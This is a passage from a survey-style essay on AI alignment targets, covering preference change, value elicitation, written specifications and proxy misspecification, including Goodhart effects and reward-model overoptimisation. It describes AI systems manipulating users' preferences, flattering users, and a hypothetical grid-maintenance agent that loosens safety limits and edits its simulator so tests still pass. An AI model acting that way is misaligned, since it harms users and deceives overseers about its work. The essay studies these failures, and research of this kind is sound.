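Here *v* is how fast the world changes, *w* is how fast the person learns from it, α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how fast the assistant updates its record. With α = 0.2, the person falls three times as far behind as they would without the assistant if λ = 0.1, and 21 times as far behind if λ = 0.01. People in the model keep using an assistant that agrees with them even when both are out of date.

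Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment should adapt as people change. But their model assumes that some set of values suits the world best, and its assistants only pull people towards the values they used to hold. The model doesn't cover an assistant that gains from making people easier to satisfy, like the one that converts Bob, and faster updating may not protect people from that kind of assistant.

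The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, proposes weighing the values of a person's past, present and future selves. In Bob's case, leaving him alone is the better choice if his usual self gets more than about 65% of the weight. The method doesn't determine that weight, or whether the converted Bob's values should count at all if he will exist only because the AI creates him.

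### Welfare and values as a way out

A person can be wrong about what is good for them, so a welfare target may avoid the problem, depending on the theory of welfare. Suppose an AI persuades Cleo to expect so little from life that option A satisfies her desires as well as it satisfies Ana's and Ben's. On a desire theory, A now gives all three people a welfare of 6. It beats B and C under the sum, the product and the worst-off rule, so all three rules reward the persuasion. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's proofs exclude this case by assuming that preferences never change.

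Hedonism avoids the choice between versions of Cleo because it counts how she feels, not what she wants. But it still rewards persuading her if she ends up feeling better. An objective list that values health or friendship can remove that reward by leaving Cleo's score for A at 1. The list is then what Carroll and colleagues call a privileged reward function, and somebody has to choose it and defend it to the people whose preferences it overrides.

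Values change too, and *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems will help to change them. It claims that any fixed statement of values will poorly fit the world that AI creates, because words such as "fairness" take on new meanings once AI systems trade in markets. It adds that retraining on new preference data won't help, because people express their preferences in the old vocabulary. This seems too strong, since people can also revise their vocabulary, though perhaps not as fast as the technology changes.

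Values have one advantage over a bare ranking because they include reasons. If the usual Bob dislikes conspiracy theories because he cares about the truth, an AI has grounds for treating him differently from Diana, who may have no comparable reason for staying on the couch. But an AI that can change Bob's preferences may also be able to change the reasons he gives.

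## Following values that people articulate

Some researchers want to base alignment targets on reasons like Bob's concern for the truth, by asking people what they care about and not just recording what they choose. This approach is still unusual. Most of the 94 value alignment papers examined in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* use preferences as a stand-in for values.

### What a ranking leaves out

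*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the usual approach "preferentist". This approach models people as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and it treats alignment as satisfying one person's preferences or everyone's combined. The paper's main objection is that a preference records which option someone favours but not why.

The reason for a person's choice matters when an AI has to deal with a new situation. Suppose someone takes the train instead of flying. The choice alone doesn't show whether they did it to save money or to reduce their emissions. An assistant that finds a very cheap flight should suggest it in the first case but not in the second.

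Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates something, as "honest", "healthy" and "funny" do. "Better" is thin, because it evaluates without describing. Thick concepts can take a lot of work to apply. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, one has to determine what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three steps. People evaluate the options by several separate standards, weigh those standards against each other where they can, and then decide. A utility function contains only the result of the weighing, and it assumes that the weighing always succeeds.

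### Options that nobody can rank

Two values are incommensurable if no common scale can measure both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can either stay in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person might think about the choice for years without coming to prefer either option.

Someone who can't weigh freedom against security when deciding whether to emigrate has what philosophers call a preferential gap, which is different from indifference. If they were indifferent, an extra £100 for emigrating would lead them to emigrate, but with a preferential gap they would probably still be unable to decide.

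No utility function can represent a gap. The person prefers emigrating with £100 to emigrating without it, so the function must assign these two options different numbers. But the person has no preference between staying and either of them, so the function would have to assign staying the same number as both.

The same thing can happen with Ana, Ben and Cleo. Suppose they agree that total welfare and the welfare of the worst-off person both matter, but have no fixed rate for trading one off against the other. B and C are both better than A on each count. C has a higher total than B (16 against 15), while B has a higher minimum (5 against 3), so there is a gap between them. Now suppose a new option, B+, gives each person 0.1 more than B. It is clearly better than B, but its total of 15.3 is still below 16, so the gap with C remains.

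Complete rankings are usually defended on the grounds that people without them can be exploited. Someone who holds B+, a better version of B, might agree to swap it for C, and later to swap C for B, ending up worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by Thornley and Petersen, reply that people can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. Someone who has given up B+ for C would then refuse B. An agent can therefore avoid this trap without maximising expected utility.

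Ordinary preference data hides these gaps because annotators have to pick a winner. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will appear irrational to a system that learns from the choices, because the person may answer differently each time. Suppose an annotator picks at random between B and C and between B+ and C, but always picks B+ over B. The Bradley–Terry model can't fit all these answers, because it would have to give all three options the same score to fit the random ones while scoring B+ far above B to fit the reliable ones.

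Annotators could be allowed to answer "I can't compare these", but the machine would still have to act. *The Specification Trap* argues that keeping separate scores only postpones the problem. When the machine must choose between B and C, it has to apply some hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time.

This is a fair objection, but an incomplete ranking is still useful. From it, the machine can rule out A and infer that people haven't settled the choice between B and C. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that a system with a complete ranking would steadily push people towards particular careers or forms of society before they had formed a preference about them.

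### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against price. For broader systems, they want the target to be a set of standards suited to the system's social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A general assistant, for example, would have to live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

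Some current training data already resembles this. When annotators judge how well a response follows instructions, they assess whether it is a good example of its kind rather than whether it makes the user's life better overall.

A role can provide guidance when someone's preferences conflict. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later request for fast food, then tells it to order some. Her preferences don't settle what it should do, but people have views about how a good assistant should behave and could agree on a rule in advance. The answer may depend on the role, so someone has to decide which role the assistant fills. A good personal assistant might place the order, while a good dietitian might remind Alice of her earlier request.

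Gaps in a system's ranking of outcomes can also help keep it within its role. An assistant that adds up its reward across everything a user asks for has a reason to steer the user towards easy requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the assistant should rank outcomes only within a given sequence of requests, leaving outcomes that follow different sequences unranked against each other. It would then try to do each task well without preferring that the user had asked for something else. They say it remains unclear how to engineer this at scale.

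Within one context, this target can be an ordinary utility function. The standards are harder to formalise. One suggested tool is the argumentation framework, which takes a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which others, and computes which sets of arguments can be accepted together. People still have to supply the arguments and judge whether one undermines another.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

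In a much older proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggests that a superintelligent AI should start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had become who they would like to be and had matured further together.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is to have box B, even though he has decided on box A. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would extrapolate to a Fred who has outgrown it and would not count the wish to kill.

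An extrapolation can go wrong in three ways, which Yudkowsky calls spread, muddle and distance. Spread is how unpredictable the person's future wishes are. Muddle is how much the person contradicts themselves, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if they weren't offered one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

The AI acts where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few people strongly object. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%, so this is not majority rule. The AI needs more agreement to steer towards a specific future than to prevent one. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should fail visibly and safely.

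In the three-person example, Ana and Ben each prefer A to B by 1 point, but Cleo would lose 4 points, so her objection might block A. It is less clear whether objections would block C, since Ana would gain 4 points compared with B while Ben and Cleo would lose 3 between them. This assumes that their extrapolated selves would still care only about their own welfare, and reflection might change that.

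None of these ideas comes with a formula. Yudkowsky calls the three measures ad hoc and describes the procedure for turning knowledge of Fred's brain into Fred's volition as "something complicated". Weighing the strength of different people's wishes also requires interpersonal comparison. Even for one person, the answer may not be unique. Yudkowsky expects different possible futures of Fred to produce different designs for an AI.

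Another objection is that the target gives individuals no guaranteed influence over how other people's wishes affect them. Suppose an AI implements the target by simulating a delegate for each person and letting the delegates bargain. Ben wants Ana and Cleo to suffer, but his delegate will drop this demand in exchange for extra resources. The more suffering Ben wants, the more resources the other delegates will give up to prevent it, so he gains resources by being cruel.

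Reflection might remove Ben's hatred, as it removes Fred's. But someone who sincerely believes that heretics deserve punishment may still believe it after learning more and thinking longer. Yudkowsky's requirement of broad agreement would offer some protection, but each person's safety would still depend on what the rest of the group wants.

One remedy is to count a wish about Ana only if it expresses concern for her well-being or if she would approve of the AI counting it. This would exclude Ben's wish to hurt her. It is less clear what this implies for his ordinary preference for A over B, which isn't about Cleo, though satisfying it would leave her 4 points worse off.

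### Scoring a norm against a value

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, give an explicit formula. They score norms, which are rules that govern behaviour, by how well they promote a value such as equality. They represent each person's version of a value as a function Prf(s, s′), which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how much better or worse state s′ is than state s according to that value. The alignment of a norm with the value is then

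(sum of Prf(state before, state after) over every step of every path) / (total number of steps)

A path is a sequence of states that can occur when the norm applies. If there are too many paths, a computer can sample them at random.

Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players get 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets nothing. The norm can be no tax, a one-third tax on all gains, or an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9.

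On a strict reading of equality, a step scores well if it narrows the relative gap, which is the difference between the players' totals divided by the larger total. The intermediate gaps cancel when the scores are added up, so only the gaps at the start and end matter. Suppose both players start with nothing, and over ten rounds one always cooperates while the other defects five times.

| Tax | Cooperator's total | Other player's total | Relative gap |
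|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 75 | 0.60 |
| One-third | 20 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Incremental | 15 | 35 | 0.57 |

The one-third tax reduces both totals in proportion, so it doesn't affect the gap. The incremental tax scores best, as it did in the simulations by Sierra and colleagues, even though it leaves the poorer player with half as much as they would have without a tax.

Sierra and colleagues also tried three other functions that someone might use to define "equality", including one that counts only the person's own gain. In simulations where that person always cooperated and the other player chose at random, the incremental tax ranked first under the strict reading and last under the selfish one.

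The formula is exact once somebody supplies Prf, but Prf contains most of what people disagree about. Sierra and colleagues leave to future work how facts about a state produce these numbers and how to combine different people's values. They also treat all transitions as equally likely, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) adapts the approach to Markov decision processes, which give each transition its own probability.

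### Moral graphs

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) interview people to find out what their values are. The paper defines a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to in a certain kind of choice and considers part of living well, not just a means to an end. For example, when someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, checking that it is open is only a means to an end, but looking for a place where they can talk intimately reflects a value.

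The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do, and said what the chatbot should consider in its answer. An interviewer built on GPT-4 then asked about choices the participants had made themselves and what they had considered when making them. It summarised each person's value on a card with a title, a short description and a list of things to attend to. This worked for 97% of participants, including some who started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

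Participants then read three stories, also written by GPT-4, in which someone moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. A value counts as wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might, for example, clarify what was important about the other or balance it with further concerns. Where most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

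To find the wisest values in each context, they used PageRank, the method that Google developed to rank web pages. Suppose three values each have a single arrow, pointing to P, and P has a single arrow, pointing to Q. In the usual version of PageRank, each value gets a base score, say 1, plus 85% of the scores of the values that point to it. P therefore scores 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55, and Q scores 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02. Q ranks first even though only one arrow points to it, because that arrow comes from a highly ranked value.

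This can bring specialist knowledge to the top of the ranking. Among participants who had had an abortion or considered one, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. But a single mistaken arrow can also move a value to the top, as the arrow from P to Q shows. The method assumes that if Q is wiser than P, and P is wiser than a third value, then Q is also wiser than the third.

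About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought that their own value had ended up in a fair position. But the study did not include training a model on the graph, so these figures don't show whether people would approve of how such a model behaved.

The larger concern is that the agreement Klingefjord and colleagues found may partly reflect GPT-4's persuasiveness. GPT-4 wrote stories designed to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants then judged whether the change was one. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

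A moral graph could recommend different options to Ana, Ben and Cleo in different situations, even if the welfare numbers were the same. They might agree that it is wiser to focus on whoever would have least when dividing emergency supplies, which favours B, and on the total when investing in a shared business, which favours C. The graph and the ranking method are formal, but a language model or a person has to judge which context applies. If the three can't agree on an arrow, the graph contains no recommendation on that point. This happened for about 4% of the conflicts in the study, and the researchers suggest voting or separate models for unresolved cases.

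### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) turn these ideas into a research programme. They want both AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", which give values an explicit structure. They argue that aligning AI systems is not enough, because institutions distort values too. For example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for a recommender system, a count of daily users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market.

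Proponents of thick models of value reject preference rankings partly because a person's ranking of career above relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. They also reject unstructured text, such as a list of principles, because it can mix values with slogans, policies and goals. A thick model should separate values from signals such as addictions and passing fads, represent commitments that people share, and include enough of the reasoning behind a value to apply it in new situations. For example, an assistant helping someone with their health might establish that they want vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

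Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. The approach has no single formula, and candidates include values cards and models of what people could reasonably agree to. The researchers concede that it is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

They also criticise economists who try to correct preferences for bias or addiction, because deciding which conditions distort a choice requires judgments that preferences don't contain. Thick models need the same judgments. A designer who excludes compulsive scrolling from the list of values has judged what is worth caring about. The thick approach has the advantage of making this judgment explicit, so other people can dispute it.

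### Written specifications

AI companies already publish text describing how their models should behave. Edelman and colleagues cite Anthropic's constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec as examples of values written as text without an underlying theory of what a value is.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* quotes a principle from Anthropic's early constitution for choosing the response "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive to a non-western audience". To follow it, a model has to guess how a very large and varied group of people would react.

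Klingefjord and colleagues tested how such principles apply to a conversation with a parent whose child refuses to take prescribed Ritalin. They had Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, pick the most relevant principle at each turn. One principle it picked was not to offer medical advice, which limits how far the model can satisfy a parent who wants some. Another was to choose the response "most supportive and encouraging of life, liberty, and personal security". This names values but doesn't settle whether the child's freedom to refuse matters more than doing well at school.

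Principles chosen through public consultation can still be vague. When Anthropic researchers asked members of the public for principles in 2023, the statements that won support included "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun".

Principles can also conflict. *The Specification Trap* points out that "be helpful and harmless" states a conflict without resolving it. One solution is strict priority, where a lower-ranked principle matters only when options tie on the higher-ranked one. Benavoli and colleagues use this to ensure that no amount of success at a task can justify evading a shutdown instruction, and suggest that a developer's instructions could similarly take priority over a user's.

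Even strict priorities need interpretation. Suppose a machine's specification is to leave nobody badly off and, subject to that, to maximise total welfare. The machine picks C if "badly off" means a welfare below 3, but B if it means a welfare below 4.

*The Specification Trap* warns that the meaning of a specification can also change. The paper imagines an assistant that must obtain consent, which its developers take to mean explicit approval. As users grow attached to the assistant, they start approving things that they would never have accepted otherwise. The assistant still follows the text, but the text no longer protects users as the developers intended. The paper criticises specifications that have stopped changing, so regular revision would answer part of this criticism.

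Asking people for their values more directly has its own difficulties. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analyses instructions that 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of them asked for. The 49% who asked for it meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. The answers averaged 40 words and probably reflect whatever came to mind first. Two researchers who independently coded a sample of them for values reached only moderate agreement (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

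Open questions let people describe their values in their own words but produce vague answers. A guided interview produces more precise answers, but the interviewer helps to write them.

A clear and popular principle may still have little effect on behaviour. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when the company released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but the model's training had rewarded users' approval. To turn written principles into a training target, developers have to score the model's behaviour against them, and the model learns from those scores rather than from the principles' intended meaning.

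### Objective standards in place of preferences

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that some standards for AI should not depend on people's values at all. They want AI to be as competent as possible within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above this "floor", systems can adapt to different cultures and reasonable disagreements about values.

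They mainly argue that people say they want accuracy and honesty but reward agreement and confidence, so developers should test a system against something other than approval. Developers could score forecasts by what happens, medical recommendations by clinical outcomes, and honesty by whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities.

Honesty has to be a constraint rather than one goal among several, because a system that maximised good outcomes would learn to tell useful lies. For example, exaggerating a treatment's benefits may persuade more patients to take it. Kazeev and Phan would forbid such exaggeration however much it helped. Their AI could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial.

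They also reject the negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, arguing that people with harmful values could negotiate harmful standards. More broadly, they claim that human preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. But one of their examples is elites who enrich themselves at the public's expense, which is a reason not to let a few people's preferences dominate rather than a reason against giving weight to everyone's.

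The floor also depends partly on human values. Kazeev and Phan defend it as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, which is an appeal to informed preferences. They accept that honesty can't be absolute in practice, because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch. They therefore set the standard somewhat above that of the surrounding society, so how strict it is depends partly on that society.

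Lawfulness can conflict with the rest of the floor. If a law requires an AI to omit information, as the European "right to be forgotten" does, Kazeev and Phan say it should comply as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission where it can. If a government requires an AI to endorse a falsehood, they concede that the developer must either obey or leave the market.

The floor also leaves many choices open. An AI could recommend A, B or C to Ana, Ben and Cleo and still be competent, accurate, honest and lawful. Kazeev and Phan judge competence by the user's goal and treat disputes over goals as legitimate disagreements about values, so their standards can't determine which option the AI should choose.

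## What happens when the target is slightly wrong

Whichever target developers choose, the function a machine maximises will differ from it somewhere. Surveys leave things out, annotators misjudge responses, and a learned utility function is only an estimate. How much this matters depends mainly on where the errors occur.

### Small errors everywhere

Suppose the proxy is within ε of the true utility for every outcome. The maximiser picks the outcome that the proxy ranks highest, which the proxy may overrate by up to ε. The proxy may also underrate the best outcome by up to ε. It can therefore put the wrong outcome on top only if the two differ in true utility by 2ε or less, so

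loss from maximising the proxy ≤ 2ε

The same limit holds for policies, because a policy's score is an average over outcomes, and the average of errors no larger than ε is also no larger than ε.

For example, suppose Ana's welfare under C is really 7, and the table overstates it by 2. A machine that maximises the sum still calculates 16 for C and 15 for B, so it picks C. C's true total is 14, so picking it loses 1 point relative to B. The bound allows a loss of up to 4, but a loss that large would require the table to understate B as well.

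The guarantee is only useful if ε is small compared with the difference in value between the best and worst policies. For the assistant that made its owner pack every day and never leave, the learned reward was wrong by 3 points for one kind of day, so the bound allowed a loss of 6 points a day. The best and worst policies differed by only about 2.

### Small errors on average

Developers usually test a proxy on a sample, which shows its average error, so they rarely know its largest error. Suppose a proxy rates a million outcomes correctly except for the worst one, which it rates as the best. Its average error is at most a millionth of the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes, but a system that maximises the proxy will pick the worst outcome.

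*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a correlation between a proxy and a target in a reference sample doesn't guarantee that the same policy maximises both. It adds that this doesn't mean every proxy is harmful or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse.

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether this happens depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose each option's score is its true utility plus an independent error, and that utilities and errors follow bell curves with the same spread. Options that score 6 points above average are then truly 3 points better than average, on average, and those that score 8 points above are 4 points better, so searching harder for high scores still finds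 better options.

If very large errors are much more common than in a bell curve, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and the options with those scores may be no better than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the term "weak Goodhart's law" for cases where further optimisation is useless and "strong Goodhart's law" for cases where it does harm.

The rarity of large errors is not enough for safety if the errors favour bad options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of true value. In one of its cases, the less valuable an option is, the more the measure tends to overrate it. Pushing the measure up then drives the true value towards zero, its minimum, and does so faster when very large errors are rarer.

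### Leaving something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by a list of features, all of which people want more of, and study a proxy that counts only some of them. Resources are limited in their model, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another.

If the machine settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature falls to its lowest possible level. Otherwise the machine could reduce an omitted feature a little, use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

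Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, and the squares of these four features can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement quality. If no feature can fall below zero, the best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. The system instead ends up with about 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the other two, for a total of 14.1. Suppose it started with 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being. The total across all four could rise from 16 to 20 before falling to 14.1, so the proxy would look excellent if someone checked early.

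Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually does unlimited damage. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, tests this claim on a smaller example with two features, *x* and *y*, which could stand for happiness and beauty. True utility is *x* + *y*, neither feature can be negative, and

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when *x* and *y* are both about 3.32. A machine that maximises *x* alone sets *x* to 4.25 and *y* to 0. True utility then falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started at (2, 2), so maximising a bad proxy can still leave people slightly better off.

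Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a compactness condition. It requires that, for any level of utility, the states that reach at least that level within the available resources form a closed and bounded set, so nobody can keep moving in one direction forever without running out of resources or falling below that level. The definition ignores the lower limits on features.

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees damage only if some omitted feature can fall far enough. The example satisfies compactness, but *y* can't go below zero, so people who start at (2, 2) don't lose. If *y* could fall to −10, true utility would end at about −5.7. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. Squeezing *x* + *y* into a scale from 0 to 1 keeps all outcomes in the same order and leaves maximising *x*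 as bad an idea as before, but compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every best available state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never achieves the best outcome.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every available state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started.

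Minimal Balance holds in the example from either starting point, while Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2). Both conditions require less of the utility function than compactness does. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of outcomes, and Minimal Balance requires only knowing which ones are best.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but designers can use it to check whether people would be worse off than today if whatever the target leaves out fell as low as it could, however much everything else improved. For example, if a university department maximises its number of publications, designers would ask whether any number of papers could make up for their having no significance.

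Neth also compares the loss with what a designer would have to give up to avoid it. In the example, maximising *x* loses 2.4 points compared with maximising the true target, so it would be worth sacrificing up to 2.4 points to measure *y* properly. The model has no uncertainty and describes only where optimisation ends up, so a designer can't use it to work out how soon the problem starts.

### One wrong outcome or one wrong weight

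A proxy can fail even if it covers everything that matters. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who test an AI system's values before deployment and release it if those values are close enough to human ones. The paper defines a proxy as catastrophic if every way of optimising it ever harder drives expected human value down to the worst level available.

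Suppose both humans and the system rate states from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best imaginable, and the test limits how many ratings may differ. If humans consider no available state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass as soon as the test tolerates a single wrong rating. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a system that controls two railway switches as two trains approach:

| Trains that turn | Human value | Proxy value |
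|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 only | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both, so they crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four states, but maximising it still causes the crash. With 20 switches there would be about a million states, and the test would have to rule out an error in any of them.

States that humans consider perfect provide some protection against a catastrophic proxy, because such a proxy must underrate all of them and overrate a terrible one. If ten states are perfect and human ratings take at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must contain at least 11 errors.

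When states vary continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough. Suppose the test requires the proxy to be within 0.01 of human ratings in 99.9999% of sampled cases. A proxy that matches the human ratings except for a spike at the worst state can still pass if the spike is narrow enough. Enough optimisation will find the spike. If the proxy were within 0.01 everywhere, the 2ε bound would limit the loss to 0.02.

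Wrong weights can also cause a catastrophe. Cross and colleagues consider proxies that include every feature humans value but trade them off at different rates than humans do. They prove that every state on the Pareto frontier, where increasing any feature requires reducing another, is optimal under some proxy of this kind. A restaurant's AI whose objective includes both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served might therefore sacrifice satisfaction completely.

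Options A, B and C are all on the frontier if the features are Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's welfare. A proxy that counts everyone's welfare but gives Ben's more than three times its proper weight still makes the machine pick A, which has the lowest total.

The theorem covers every possible error in the weights, including enormous ones. In Neth's example, small errors do much less damage:

| Proxy | Final *x* | Final *y* | True utility | Loss |
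|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0 |
| 2*x* + *y* | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 | 0.17 |
| 10*x* + *y* | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 | 1.60 |
| *x* only | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 2.40 |

Here, even a rough guess at the weight of *y* is much better than leaving *y* out. This result depends on *x* and *y* trading off smoothly. With only a few options, as with Ana, Ben and Cleo, a small change in the weights can switch the choice from one option to another.

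### Existence and likelihood

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. To calculate that likelihood, they would need to know how probable each proxy is. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, so a proxy with a narrow spike at the worst possible state seems unlikely. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, so a general preference for simplicity isn't enough to establish how likely such a proxy is.

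A simple proxy can also have a spike because data is missing. Suppose the railway system minimises the delays that trains report. If crashed trains report nothing, a crash counts as zero delay and gets a perfect score.

Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that developers should limit the optimisation of general-purpose AI because nobody can know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. They add that a trained model wouldn't fully satisfy even a perfectly written objective, because its capacity and training data are limited and training stops before it finds the best solution. They also consider it plausible that strong optimisation turns harmful by default. That goes too far, since not knowing what form an error takes isn't evidence that it takes a harmful one. But if the possible harm is irreversible, their case for caution doesn't depend on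 this claim.

### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information an objective needs to contain to be safe when a very capable agent pursues it. They study objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that produce them, and that designers fix before the agent learns how its environment works.

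They define catastrophe as performance below a chosen threshold between two levels. The upper level is the performance of a robot controlled by a random neural network, which would probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The lower level is the performance of a superintelligent robot that maximised a random reward function. It would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, which would probably be a disaster.

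A simple case shows why safety takes so much information. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and each outcome is randomly assigned to one of 1,000 groups. The agent will be able to reach the outcomes in only one group. For the reachable outcome it ranks highest to be safe half the time, the objective needs about 4 bits of information about that group. But the designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the objective must cover all 1,000. That takes about 4,000 bits, although the agent will use only the bits about one group.

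The general theorem has the same form:

bits needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL divergence

For each outcome, there is some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. Attainability is the highest of these chances. The KL divergence, here in bits, measures how far the safety threshold is above what an agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve. If the divergence is 4 bits and attainability is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits. An objective of that size would fit on a laptop, but a choice between two responses provides at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 4 billion comparisons.

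Marklund and colleagues apply this to an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any code change accepted. Designers could forbid this trick, but they can't list every trick in advance. Specifying one outcome in full might take terabytes, and designers might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

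The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences don't work this way, because someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes with equal value. They argue that the requirement stays huge because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. This is the weakest part of the argument, because an agent may have almost no chance of producing one exact sequence of events but an excellent chance of keeping the lights on somehow. If it could reach some broad, safe cluster half the time, the attainability factor would be 2 instead of a billion.

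They also prove that a poor proxy can be useful if something limits the agent's capabilities, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. It compares proxies with the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's exact preferences. If some of these policies are better than others, even a tiny amount of information about preferences is enough for some proxy, optimised only weakly, to beat all of them on average. The theorem doesn't identify that proxy or the right amount of optimisation, and the improvement may be very small.

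### Overoptimisation in reward models

Experiments with language models show a similar rise and fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed the curve

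gain = d × (α − β × log d)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy reward model. The gain rises, peaks and then falls. Whatever α and β are, the formula implies that the whole gain has disappeared once the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

Larger language models gained less from optimisation but peaked at a similar divergence from the starting model. In this setup, a penalty on divergence limited how far the model moved, but at a given divergence it raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score.

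Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same curve fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

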